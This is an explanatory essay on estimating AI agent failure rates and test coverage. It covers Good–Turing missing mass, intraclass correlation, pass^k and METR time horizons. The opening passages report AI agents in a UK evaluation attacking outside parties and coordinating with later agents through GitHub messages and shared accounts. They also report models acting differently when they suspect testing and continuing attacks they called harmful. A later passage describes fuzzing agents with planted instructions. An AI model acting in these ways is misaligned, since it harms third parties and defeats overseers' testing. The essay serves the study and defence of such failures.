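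The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files with instructions for reusing them, which later agents found and used. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours that arose mainly from one agent's sustained activity. The effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision, was therefore probably below 122. If it was half that, the interval for all seven models would widen to about 3.5% to 18%. AISI also halted the evaluation when it discovered the attack, and stopping because of a failure tends to make the estimated rate slightly too high.

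Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cyber evaluations and found three incidents, about two per 100,000. That rate is nearly 4,000 times lower than AISI's, but the two measure different things. Anthropic counted cases in which a model got out of a supposedly sealed environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. This could happen only if somebody had misconfigured the environment, whereas AISI's agents had internet access from the start. Neither figure can be used as the rate at which AI agents in general attack outsiders.

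AISI has since studied a wider range of situations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios where a model receives a cybersecurity challenge and might attack people unconnected with it. A hundred scenarios support a broader claim than one challenge does, but the claim covers only simulations, which models may recognise. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of a related experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Opus 5.5 attacked less than earlier Anthropic models, and they think part of the improvement may come from its suspicion that it was being tested. If so, its attack rate is lower in simulations than it would be in real use, and more simulated runs wouldn't correct the error.

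Asking a model what it would do is no substitute for running it. In that related experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the task from an edited summary of the original incident and separately asked the model about the same situation. Six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people.

### How much of the next run is new

The number of kinds of run matters for estimating coverage, though not for estimating a failure rate. The standard measure of what a sample has missed is the missing mass, the probability that the next run belongs to a kind the sample doesn't contain. If a sample of 1,000 runs includes 40 kinds, and those kinds account for 97% of runs in the population, the missing mass is 3%.

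The tester doesn't know the population's probabilities, so it may seem impossible to measure what the sample lacks. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the solution to the work of Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. Biologists now use it to decide how many more genomes they need to sequence. The Good–Turing estimate is

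missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of runs)

This works because each run in the sample can be treated as the next run after the others. Its kind is new to the others exactly when that kind occurs once in the full sample, and the Good–Turing estimate is the share of runs for which this is true. It estimates the missing mass of a sample with one run fewer, so it is slightly too high on average. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

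If every trajectory in the sample is unique, the estimated chance that the next run will follow a new trajectory is 1, as the first premise of the argument against sampled tests claims. But this has no bearing on the failure rate. Suppose 1,000 random runs of the maintenance agent all follow different trajectories and none contains an unauthorised deletion. The next run will almost certainly follow a new trajectory, but by the rule of three, the tester can still be 95% confident that its chance of containing an unauthorised deletion is below about 0.3%.

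The missing mass does depend on how finely the tester distinguishes kinds. The figures in this table are invented, for 1,000 runs of the maintenance agent:

| What counts as one kind of run | Kinds seen | Kinds seen exactly once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full text of the trajectory | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| The sequence of actions with their targets | 960 | 930 | 93% |
| The sequence of action types only | 610 | 480 | 48% |
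| The set of folders in which the agent changed or deleted anything | 85 | 30 | 3% |
| Whether the agent deleted anything at all | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The rows use the same runs and differ only in the abstraction, which is the tester's rule for grouping different trajectories as one kind. Readers learn very little from a report that the sample covers 97% of behaviour unless it also states the rule.

A tester can also group runs by similarity, without defining kinds in advance. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good–Turing estimate to any data with a measure of distance. The tester chooses a distance r, and the estimate is the share of runs that are farther than r from every other run. For agents, the distance might be the number of actions one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into another. At r = 0, only identical sequences match, which gives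 the ordinary estimate. At r = 1, a run with one extra action also matches the same run without it. As r grows, the estimate falls or stays the same.

Kinds of trajectory that don't appear in the sample can't add more to the failure rate than their total probability, which is the missing mass. If the missing mass is 3%, they add at most 3 percentage points, even if every run in them fails. If it is 100%, this limit is useless, and the tester has to rely on Hoeffding's bound.

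An estimate of 0% deserves some suspicion. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against assigning zero probability to everything missing from a sample. It also reports a proof that, without some assumption about the population, no estimator can reliably keep the ratio of estimated to true missing mass close to 1, however large the sample. In a large sample, the Good–Turing estimate may be off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but if the true value is also a tenth of a percentage point, the estimate could be zero or double the true value. A tester who worries about a rare situation, such as the broken nightly backup, should therefore test it on purpose.

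### What a unit of coverage has to provide

A company with a good estimate of its overall failure rate still benefits from knowing the rate for each kind of run, because the mix of work changes. If disk-space tickets, the riskier kind, become more common, the company can calculate the new overall rate from the rates for each kind, but not from the old overall rate alone. It can also use the rates for each kind to decide where to keep a human in the loop.

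The calculation is the earlier sum over tasks, with any kind u in place of the task:

failure rate = sum over kinds u of P(u) × P(failure | u)

To support a failure-rate estimate, a unit of coverage must meet four requirements. Testers must be able to sample it from a stated population, it must recur, failure must be about equally likely within it, and its results must combine into a failure rate for whole runs.

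Sampling from a stated population gives P(u), which a hand-picked list of edge cases does not. A company can also take these weights from its ticket records instead of the test, and then test a rare kind of ticket far more often than it occurs.

Testers can measure P(failure | u) only if kinds of run recur. If the agent fails in 5% of the runs of some kind, a tester who sees that kind once will usually see it succeed. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate within one kind is below 5% takes about 60 runs without a failure, so a unit with 100 kinds needs about 6,000 runs to show this for each kind. Testers can use the Good–Turing estimate to check early whether kinds are recurring. If it stays close to 1 as the sample grows, they aren't, and most kinds will have a single run.

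Testers examine only some runs of each kind, so failure has to be about equally likely across the runs within a kind. Suppose that in runs where the agent deletes something, it never fails when the ticket names the folder and fails in 10% of cases when the ticket is vague. If a tenth of the tested runs had vague tickets, the measured rate is 1%. That figure is right for this mix of tickets, but it doesn't match the rate in either group, and it becomes wrong when the share of vague tickets changes. Kinds don't need to be perfectly uniform, but failure rates should vary much less within kinds than between them.

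The requirement that results combine is easy to meet when each run belongs to exactly one kind, as it does when the kind is the task. It is harder when one run contains many units. A 40-step run passes through 40 states, and adding up failure rates per state would count some runs several times. If qₖ is the chance that the first failure comes at step k, given that none came before, the rate for a whole run is

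1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q₄₀)

If the chance of failure is 0.1% at every step, this comes to 3.9%. But each qₖ applies to the situations the agent reaches at step k without having failed, so a tester who samples steps in some other way will get different values.

The full trajectory meets three of these requirements but fails on recurrence. Testers can draw trajectories at random from a population, failure is uniform within each one (a given trajectory either contains the deletion or doesn't), and each run has exactly one. Sorting runs by whether the agent deleted anything gives kinds that recur in every sample, but it groups the removal of old logs with the loss of the invoices. Coarser kinds recur more often but mix more safe runs with dangerous ones, so a usable unit has to be coarser than the full trajectory and finer than whether anything was deleted.

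## The task as the unit of coverage

Testers already count tasks, which are coarser than trajectories and easy to repeat. A typical evaluation has a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, and the agent attempts each one several times. The company could run the agent 20 times on each of 50 maintenance tickets. Those 1,000 runs would give it much less information about the next ticket than one run on each of 1,000 different tickets.

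### Variation between tasks and between runs

Suppose the agent makes an unauthorised deletion in 10% of runs. If every ticket carries the same 10% risk, a second run on a ticket is as informative as a run on a new one. If the agent always fails on one ticket in ten and never on the others, one run on a ticket shows whether the agent fails on it, and the next 19 runs on it add no information.

Most agents fall somewhere in between. Write pᵢ for the failure rate on task i. The between-task variance, σ_b², is the variance of these rates. The within-task variance, σ_w², is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is how much a verdict of 0 or 1 varies when the task stays the same. The intraclass correlation is the between-task share of the total:

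ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

It is also the correlation between the verdicts of two runs on the same task. It equals 0 when every ticket has the same risk of failure and 1 when the ticket alone determines the result.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out how the two kinds of variation combine. With n randomly drawn tasks and m runs on each, the variance of the average verdict is

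σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

Adding tasks reduces both the between-task and within-task parts of the variance, but adding runs per task reduces only the within-task part. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with success rates drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, and ran each task 20 times. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Grouping the runs by task gave 7.3 points, so a tester who ignored the grouping would report an interval about a third as wide as it should be.

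### What a repeated run is worth

Compared with the same number of independent runs, the variance is larger by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect. With 20 runs per ticket and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.6 = 12.4, so the company's 1,000 runs give as much information as about 81 independent ones. The table shows other ways to allocate 1,000 runs, again with ρ = 0.6. The margins are for an agent that fails half the time.

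| Tasks | Runs per task | Effective sample size | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3 points |
| 200 | 5 | 294 | ±6 points |
| 50 | 20 | 81 | ±11 points |
| 10 | 100 | 17 | ±24 points |

With a fixed set of tasks, the effective sample size cannot exceed n/ρ, however many runs the company adds. For 50 tickets, the limit is 83. Five runs per ticket already give 74, so the last 750 of the company's 1,000 runs raise the effective sample size only to 81.

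A tester who wants the failure rate for a whole population of tasks should therefore add tasks first. If a new task cost no more than another run, the best design would be one run per task, plus a second run on some tasks to estimate ρ. Tasks usually cost more, because somebody has to write the ticket, prepare the server and check the grader. If a new task costs c times as much as a run, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

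m = √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

For c = 30 and ρ = 0.6, this comes to about 4.5 runs per task.

Extra runs are more useful when the claim is about particular tasks. The company may want to know how reliably the agent handles one ticket that arrives every month, and it can only measure this by running the agent on that ticket repeatedly. Extra runs also help more when the claim is about a score on a fixed benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu point out that enough runs can make a benchmark's own average as precise as anyone likes, while the average for the wider population stays uncertain because it includes tasks that nobody tested.

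Published intervals don't always make clear which of the two averages they describe. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, built a suite from 19 question templates, filled each with random values 30 times, and ran the suite eight times for most models. The 95% interval, calculated from the spread of the eight totals, shows how much the score would change if the same suite ran again, but not how much it would change with 19 other templates.

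Repeated runs are riskiest to rely on when no run fails. Suppose the company runs 30 tickets ten times each and sees no unauthorised deletion. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%. But if the ticket decides the result, the company has only 30 independent observations and the limit is about 10%. It can't estimate ρ from the data to find out which limit is closer, because all 300 results are the same. Unless the company has other evidence about ρ, the cautious choice is to count tickets rather than runs.

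### Correlations in two benchmarks

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the intraclass correlation on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions call for reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. The researchers used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and a random 50 of FRAMES's 824 questions, and ran most models 64 times on each question. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, so the 0.6 in the company's example is an ordinary value.

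They read a high correlation as a sign of a reliable agent, and they recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises too. But the correlation can rise while an agent's results on the same question become less consistent, as happened in their own figures. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o with web search was right 6.6% of the time, with a correlation of 0.30. GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time, with a correlation of 0.63, which the researchers take as evidence that it was more consistent. But the within-task variance implied by their numbers more than doubled, from about 0.04 to 0.09. GPT-4o was very consistent on most questions because it nearly always failed. The correlation rose because GPT-5 did well on some questions and badly on others, which increased the between-task variance about eightfold.

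An agent that succeeded in 99% of runs on every task would have an intraclass correlation of 0, the worst possible score. The intraclass correlation is useful for planning a test, but within-task variance is the better measure of an agent's consistency.

The study also shows how much the choice of formula matters. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was right in 77.3% of 3,200 runs, and Mustahsan and colleagues report an interval of about 8.5 points either side. That is about right for 50 questions with a correlation of 0.5, where 3,200 runs give about as much information as 100 independent ones. But the standard error formula they recommend earlier in the paper treats all runs as independent, and would have given an interval of 1.5 points either side. Some of the within-task variance may also come from the grader, another language model whose consistency the researchers did not check.

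### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A success rate averaged over runs hides whether an agent can be relied on for a given task. Two measures separate the possibilities. For a task with success rate s, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

pass^k = sᵏ

Pass@k is evidence of what an agent can do when somebody can try repeatedly and recognise a success. A programmer who runs the tests on five proposed patches and keeps one that works benefits from a high pass@5. An attacker who can try to break into a server 20 times benefits from a high pass@20, so pass@k is also the relevant measure for dangerous abilities. Pass^k is evidence about reliability. If the maintenance agent handles a monthly ticket safely 99% of the time, the chance of a full year without an unauthorised deletion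 is 0.99¹², or about 89%. Pass@k would be useless to this company, since an agent that deleted the invoices in half its runs would still have a pass@5 of about 97%.

Testers don't know s, and putting the observed success rate into the formula for pass^k gives a result that is too high on average. An unbiased estimate is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With C successes in N runs, this is

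(number of ways to choose k of the C successes) / (number of ways to choose k of the N runs)

If the agent handles a ticket safely in 9 of 10 runs, 126 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only safe runs, so the unbiased estimate of pass^5 is 50%. The simple formula gives 0.9⁵, or 59%. The unbiased estimate of pass^k requires at least k runs, so a team with five runs per task can't use it to report pass^20. If all ten runs succeed, the estimate is 100% and its estimated standard error is zero, although ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

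For a whole suite, testers have to calculate either measure for each task and then average the results. Applying the formula to the overall success rate gives a different number, because it assumes that all tasks are equally hard. In the Bjarnason study, that shortcut would greatly understate how many tasks DeepSWE-preview solved on all five attempts.

Milletarì and Kundu used the measures to compare the model Qwen-3.8-27B before and after additional training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. They tested it on 507 tasks in five kinds of business, such as retail and banking support. The average success rate rose by 4 to 14.5 points, depending on the business. Pass@5 hardly changed and pass@20 was almost identical, while the estimates of pass^k rose. Training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes. The higher averages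 also hid losses on some tasks. In banking support, where the gain was largest, the observed success rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28, though some of those changes are noise.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Many evaluations are meant only to show which of two agents is better, and this may take fewer tasks than measuring a score precisely. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) tests this on published results. For each pair of agents, Huang revealed the recorded verdicts in hundreds of task orders, stopped at various points, and applied a decision rule that either reached a conclusion or left the comparison open.

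A share of the tasks counted as enough if it met three targets. The early conclusion could contradict the full benchmark in at most 5% of cases for each direction of error. At most 5% of cases could reach a conclusion before the sample covered the required groups of tasks, such as the software projects the tasks came from. At most 25% of comparisons could end without a conclusion.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed to tell which agent scored higher | Share needed to confirm or rule out a lead above 10 points |
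|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps through code) | 585 | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (serving a simulated customer) | 278 | 25% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | about 500 | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software issues) | 300 | more than 95% | 35% |

The results depend heavily on the coverage rule. Huang required each group to appear roughly in proportion to its size. When the rule allowed one task fewer per group, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough to tell which agent scored higher. On SWE-bench Verified, the decision rule was rarely wrong after a quarter of the tasks, but only because it left 94% of comparisons undecided. Running the cheapest tasks first did worse. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter cost 12% of the full price but always missed part of the required coverage and led to several wrong conclusions.

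Huang limits the claims to completed records. The replay treats each recorded verdict as final, so a sample that agrees with the full benchmark has reproduced its ranking, including any luck in it. In the Bjarnason study, an unchanged agent's score moved by several points between passes, so some of the narrow leads on SWE-bench could reverse if the agents ran again. The percentages also don't show how many tasks a tester would need to predict which agent does better on new work.

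### METR's shortage of long tasks

Adding tasks is hardest when the tasks are long. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the non-profit evaluator METR, tracks one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress. It estimates an agent's time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the number of steps in a run. The suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an agent attempts each one about six times.

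METR (2026) explains the calculation in a note on its modelling assumptions. If a task takes a person time t, the model for an agent's chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to the agent's results. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and each task counts for less if its family is large.

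METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap to get a 95% interval for the time horizon. It draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs of each task, and then fits the curve again. Repeating this many times gives a spread of time horizons, and the interval covers the middle 95% of them. A task that happens to suit the agent can appear several times in one draw and not at all in the next, so the spread reflects the choice of tasks as well as the variation between runs. METR says that the intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, mainly because the results depend so much on which tasks are in the suite.

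Running the same tasks more times would help little. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate was 50% on each of the mixed tasks, the intraclass correlation was about 0.67, and six runs of one task gave about as much information as 1.4 independent runs.

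In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The larger suite narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 1.8–21 hours to 2.8–12 hours.

Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. Such tasks are expensive to make. METR wants each one to be a coherent piece of work that people can't easily divide among themselves, with a result that code can check. It also pays professionals to do the tasks so it can time them. Timing a 16-hour task once takes two working days, and the person may not finish. METR measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By its own analysis, four in five of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

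Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached this end of the suite in May 2026. The 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The lower end suggests that the model could complete half of the tasks of this kind that take a full working day. The upper end comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data, since no task in the suite takes more than 30 hours. If the correlation between runs on the five longest tasks were again about 0.67, six runs of each would be equivalent to about seven independent runs, and unlimited runs to seven and a half.

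A few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite, but just over 7 hours without the 34 publicly available tasks. METR attributes almost all of the drop to a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR regards the drop as an illustration of how noisy the suite's results are for long tasks.

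The shortage is worse at higher levels of reliability. METR (2026) calculates that measuring the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is also what the rule of three would suggest for a 1% failure rate. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors, because if 2% of them were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98% and appear unable to reach 99%.

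METR has since extended its measurements, and published its latest evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones. In one of the tasks that call for judgement, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The longer tasks should help with the shortage at the top of the range. The open-ended ones broaden the kind of work the suite represents, so a score that includes them measures something different from the old score.

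### Where benchmark tasks come from

An interval that accounts for variation between tasks still assumes that the tasks are a random sample from some population. Most benchmark tasks aren't, because people wrote them, or collected them and kept the ones that were clear and easy to grade. METR's bootstrap shows how much the time horizon would vary across suites of similar tasks, but METR couldn't have drawn its 228 tasks at random from a list of all such tasks, because none exists.

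When METR enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and calls this a natural result of updating the suite "without having a rigid selection criteria".

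The selection may also favour AI agents. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks with automatic pass-or-fail grading attract clear-cut tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing only much shorter tasks in real work. The companies' data have their own biases, since employees choose what to delegate and how to judge it. But METR agrees with part of the criticism, having found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole.

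More runs can't correct a bias in how the tasks were chosen, and neither can more tasks chosen in the same way. The company with the maintenance agent can avoid this bias more easily than a benchmark's makers, because it can draw at random from a list of its past tickets. It must still recreate the server as it was when each ticket arrived. If it drops the tickets for which this is difficult, it will end up with the same bias towards clean tasks.

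The task meets most of the four requirements for a unit of coverage. Its results combine easily, and every run of a task is equally likely to fail because all runs start from the same situation with the same agent. Testers can repeat a task as often as they like, though an identical ticket on an identical server will seldom come back in real use. To cover new tickets, the company needs either a random sample or broader types of ticket. It can check a type by calculating the intraclass correlation among its tickets. A value near 0 means that the tickets carry similar risks, so the company can treat them as one kind. Most benchmarks fail the requirement to sample from a stated population.

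A task also describes only the start of a run. Given the same disk-space ticket twice, the agent may open the folder of invoices in one run and never find it in the other. Counting by task treats these runs as covering the same ticket twice.

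## The state as the unit of coverage

Counting the states each run passes through would tell these two runs apart, because only one reaches a state where the agent has seen the invoices. States are also more likely to recur than trajectories, because runs that differ as a whole can pass through similar states. Software testers changed their unit of coverage in the same way decades ago, after working out how many paths even a small program has.

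### From paths to branches and states

Glenford Myers gave the standard example in *The Art of Software Testing* (1979). His program has 10 to 20 statements and a loop that repeats up to 20 times, with five possible ways through the loop each time. The number of paths is 5²⁰ + 5¹⁹ + … + 5¹, or about 10¹⁴. Myers calculated that trying them all would take about a billion years if a tester wrote, ran and checked one test every five minutes. The maintenance agent's possible paths multiply in the same way, because it has five possible actions at each step.

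Myers also pointed out that a program can pass a test on every path and still be wrong, because one path may give the right result for some values and the wrong result for others. Suppose a script should delete logs older than 90 days but instead deletes logs at least 90 days old. Tests with a 10-day-old file and a 200-day-old file take both paths and pass, and only a file exactly 90 days old exposes the mistake.

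Testers therefore settled for smaller units, such as statements and branches. If the script does nothing with recent files, a single test with a 200-day-old file executes every statement, but covering both branches of the script's decision also takes a test with a recent file. For software that moves between a few named states, such as a download that can be waiting, running, paused or finished, testers count the transitions between states. The number of these units grows in proportion to the size of the program. Joining two programs end to end adds their branch counts but multiplies their path counts.

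Other researchers tried to examine every state instead of testing a sample. A model checker is a program that explores all the states a system can reach and looks for a forbidden one. But the number of states also grows quickly, a problem called state explosion. A server with 100 files, each either present or deleted, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. Burch, Clarke and colleagues showed in *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond* (1990) that a single formula can represent a huge set of states, which works well for systems with a regular structure, such as many computer circuits. Another remedy is abstraction, which treats many detailed states as one.

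Abstraction is even more necessary for agents than for ordinary programs, because an agent's state includes everything it has read and written so far. Once two runs differ in wording, their full states never match again, even if the servers are identical. Full states therefore recur no more often than trajectories, so a tester who wants to count states has to decide which details to ignore.

### Coverage and the faults that tests find

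Coverage is a useful target only if tests with higher coverage find more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes examined this in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014) by generating 31,000 test suites for five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines and measuring how many artificial faults each suite caught. A tool creates each artificial fault by making a small change to the program, such as turning a plus into a minus. A suite catches the fault if a test that used to pass now fails, and the share of faults it catches is its mutation score.

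Suites with higher coverage generally caught more faults, but they also contained more tests. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted faults caught no better than statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps developers find poorly tested parts of a program but shouldn't be used as a target.

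Other researchers disputed how widely this result applies. At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce reported in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (2014) that statement coverage predicted mutation scores well across hundreds of open-source Java projects. In 2020 Yiqun Chen, Rahul Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, argued in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that experimenters shouldn't hold the number of tests fixed. Developers raise coverage by adding tests, so comparing randomly assembled suites of equal size doesn't reflect how they use coverage. On this view, coverage can be a good guide to which test to write next even if it ranks finished suites poorly.

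A test can't catch a fault in code it never executes, and the same is true of an agent's failures in states the test never reaches. But visiting a state once is weaker evidence about an agent than executing a branch once is about an ordinary program, because the agent may act differently the next time it reaches that state.

### Coverage measures for agents

Several researchers have adapted these ideas to agents. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes five measures, each a number from 0 to 1:

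| Unit | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Tools | tools used in the tests / tools available |
| Decision paths | distinct paths observed / estimated number of feasible paths |
| States | 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of distinct abstract states observed |
| Boundaries | extreme parameter values tried / extreme parameter values defined |
| Models | language models tested / language models the agent should support |

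A decision path is the sequence of actions and tools in a run. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures, (C₁ × C₂ × C₃ × C₄ × C₅)^(1/5), so it is zero if any measure is zero.

The tool, boundary and model measures have known denominators and are easy to calculate, but they are also easy to satisfy. The maintenance agent would probably use all its tools within a few tickets, and a test where it deletes an old log covers the deletion tool as fully as a test where it deletes the invoices.

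For paths, the denominator is unknown. Bhardwaj estimates it with a formula that ecologists use to guess how many species live in an area from a sample of animals. If testers see d distinct paths, of which f₁ occur exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the estimated total is

d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose 1,000 runs of the maintenance agent contain 85 kinds of path, 30 of them seen once and 10 seen twice. The estimated total is 85 + 900/20 = 130, so path coverage is about 65%. The Good–Turing estimate, though, gives the next run only a 3% chance of following a kind of path that is not in the sample. The two figures differ because path coverage counts rare and common kinds of path equally.

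The path score can also fall when testing improves. If one more run follows a new path, d rises to 86 and f₁ to 31, the estimated total rises to about 134, and coverage drops to about 64%. If all the paths are unique, f₂ is zero and the formula is undefined. This is likely for 40-step runs unless the tester groups actions broadly.

The state measure has no natural total to divide by, so Bhardwaj uses a curve that approaches 1 as testers find more states. The curve's constant, λ, is the number of distinct abstract states that testers expect for this type of agent. If they observe 50 states, the score is 63% when λ is 50, 86% when it is 25, and 39% when it is 100. Bhardwaj acknowledges that testers must estimate λ by testing, so they need to explore the states before they can calculate how much of them they have covered.

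Bhardwaj also proposes that test suites with higher coverage find more faults and writes that the experiments confirm this. But the 5,250 runs in that part produced figures for tokens, cost and delay, and no count of faults. The link between these five measures and fault-finding is therefore still a conjecture.

Pairs of consecutive actions are a simpler unit. Huang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation*, built a tool called StateGen that writes test programs, each of which makes a series of calls to a service. To compare how varied different sets of programs were, they calculated

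adjacent transition coverage = distinct pairs of consecutive calls / M²

where M is the number of different calls available. StateGen favours combinations of calls it has rarely used, and it covered more pairs, more quickly, than a version without this preference. Programs that GPT-4.1 wrote directly covered far fewer pairs, which suggests that asking a model to invent test cases tends to produce similar ones.

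The maintenance agent's five actions give 25 possible pairs. A single run could cover all of them in 26 steps, so a test suite can reach 100% pair coverage while revealing little about the agent. Longer sequences are more informative but more numerous, with 125 possible triples and 625 sequences of four. Huang and colleagues used adjacent pairs only to compare sets of tests, some of which wouldn't run. To guide StateGen, they used pairs of calls in which one affects data that the other needs. For the maintenance agent, this criterion would distinguish deleting a folder it has just listed from deleting one after listing something else.

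The evidence that coverage helps to find faults in agents is stronger when testers use it to steer a search than when they use it to calculate a score. A fuzzer tests software with many automatically varied inputs. An ordinary fuzzer keeps any input that makes the software take a new branch and varies it further. Branches are a poor guide to what an agent decides, so Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, built a fuzzer that keeps an input when the agent responds with a new sequence of tool calls. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can mislead an agent. With GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, the fuzzer was 33% more effective at finding vulnerabilities than a baseline without information from inside the agent. It did clearly worse without the tool-call signal.

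A search guided by novelty doesn't use the total number of possible tool sequences, so it doesn't matter that this number is enormous. The search still depends on what counts as new. The maintenance agent uses the same sequence of tools to delete old logs as to delete the invoices, so a fuzzer that compares only tool sequences won't count one as new after it has recorded the other.

### The software around the model

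Ordinary coverage measures remain useful for the harness. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how well developers test the harnesses of ten popular open-source agents, focusing on code that depends on the model's output. This includes code that reads the model's reply, selects a tool or checks whether an action is allowed. It made up about 22% of the lines on average but 32% of the branches, so it contains a disproportionate share of the decisions.

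| Agent | Model-dependent lines executed | Model-dependent branches taken | Artificial faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 83.1% | 70.9% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| PR-Agent | 27.1% | 25.8% | 16.9% |
| RD-Agent | 5.4% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Average of all ten | 44.3% | 41.2% | 33.6% |

On average, tests executed 49.5% of the lines and 36.8% of the branches in the agents' entire code. In the model-dependent code, they never ran 38% of the artificial faults and ran another 26% without detecting them, so they missed more than four in ten of the faults they ran.

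Across the ten agents, the correlation between line coverage of the model-dependent code and the share of faults caught is about 0.97. This doesn't contradict Inozemtseva and Holmes, because the agents' test suites differ greatly in size and thoroughness, and some of the correlation is automatic, since tests can't catch faults in lines they don't run.

The gaps are largest where the possible inputs are hardest to list. Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 decisions in the model-dependent code and found that tests covered every outcome for only 26% of them and no outcome for 50%. Tests covered every outcome for 38% of the decisions about tool actions, which usually have a fixed format, but for only 18% of those about error recovery and 14% of those about coordinating the agent's work. In the maintenance agent's harness, developers would be more likely to test a request to delete a file that doesn't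 exist than a command that times out halfway through a long job.

Filling these gaps reveals faults. Xiong and colleagues built a tool that writes tests for uncovered model-dependent code. It found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time of the study. It detected only 43 of 250 past bugs from the same projects, though the best competing tool detected two.

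Developers usually replace the language model with scripted replies in such tests. These tests can show that the harness blocks a forbidden deletion when the script requests one, but not how often the real model would request it.

### Looking for what a benchmark leaves out

In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in three agent safety benchmarks by trying to create failures that the benchmarks wouldn't have prevented. For each of 12 environments, such as email or travel booking, a language model listed plausible sequences of tool calls and ways each could go wrong. The model then turned these into 500 test cases with different users and requests.

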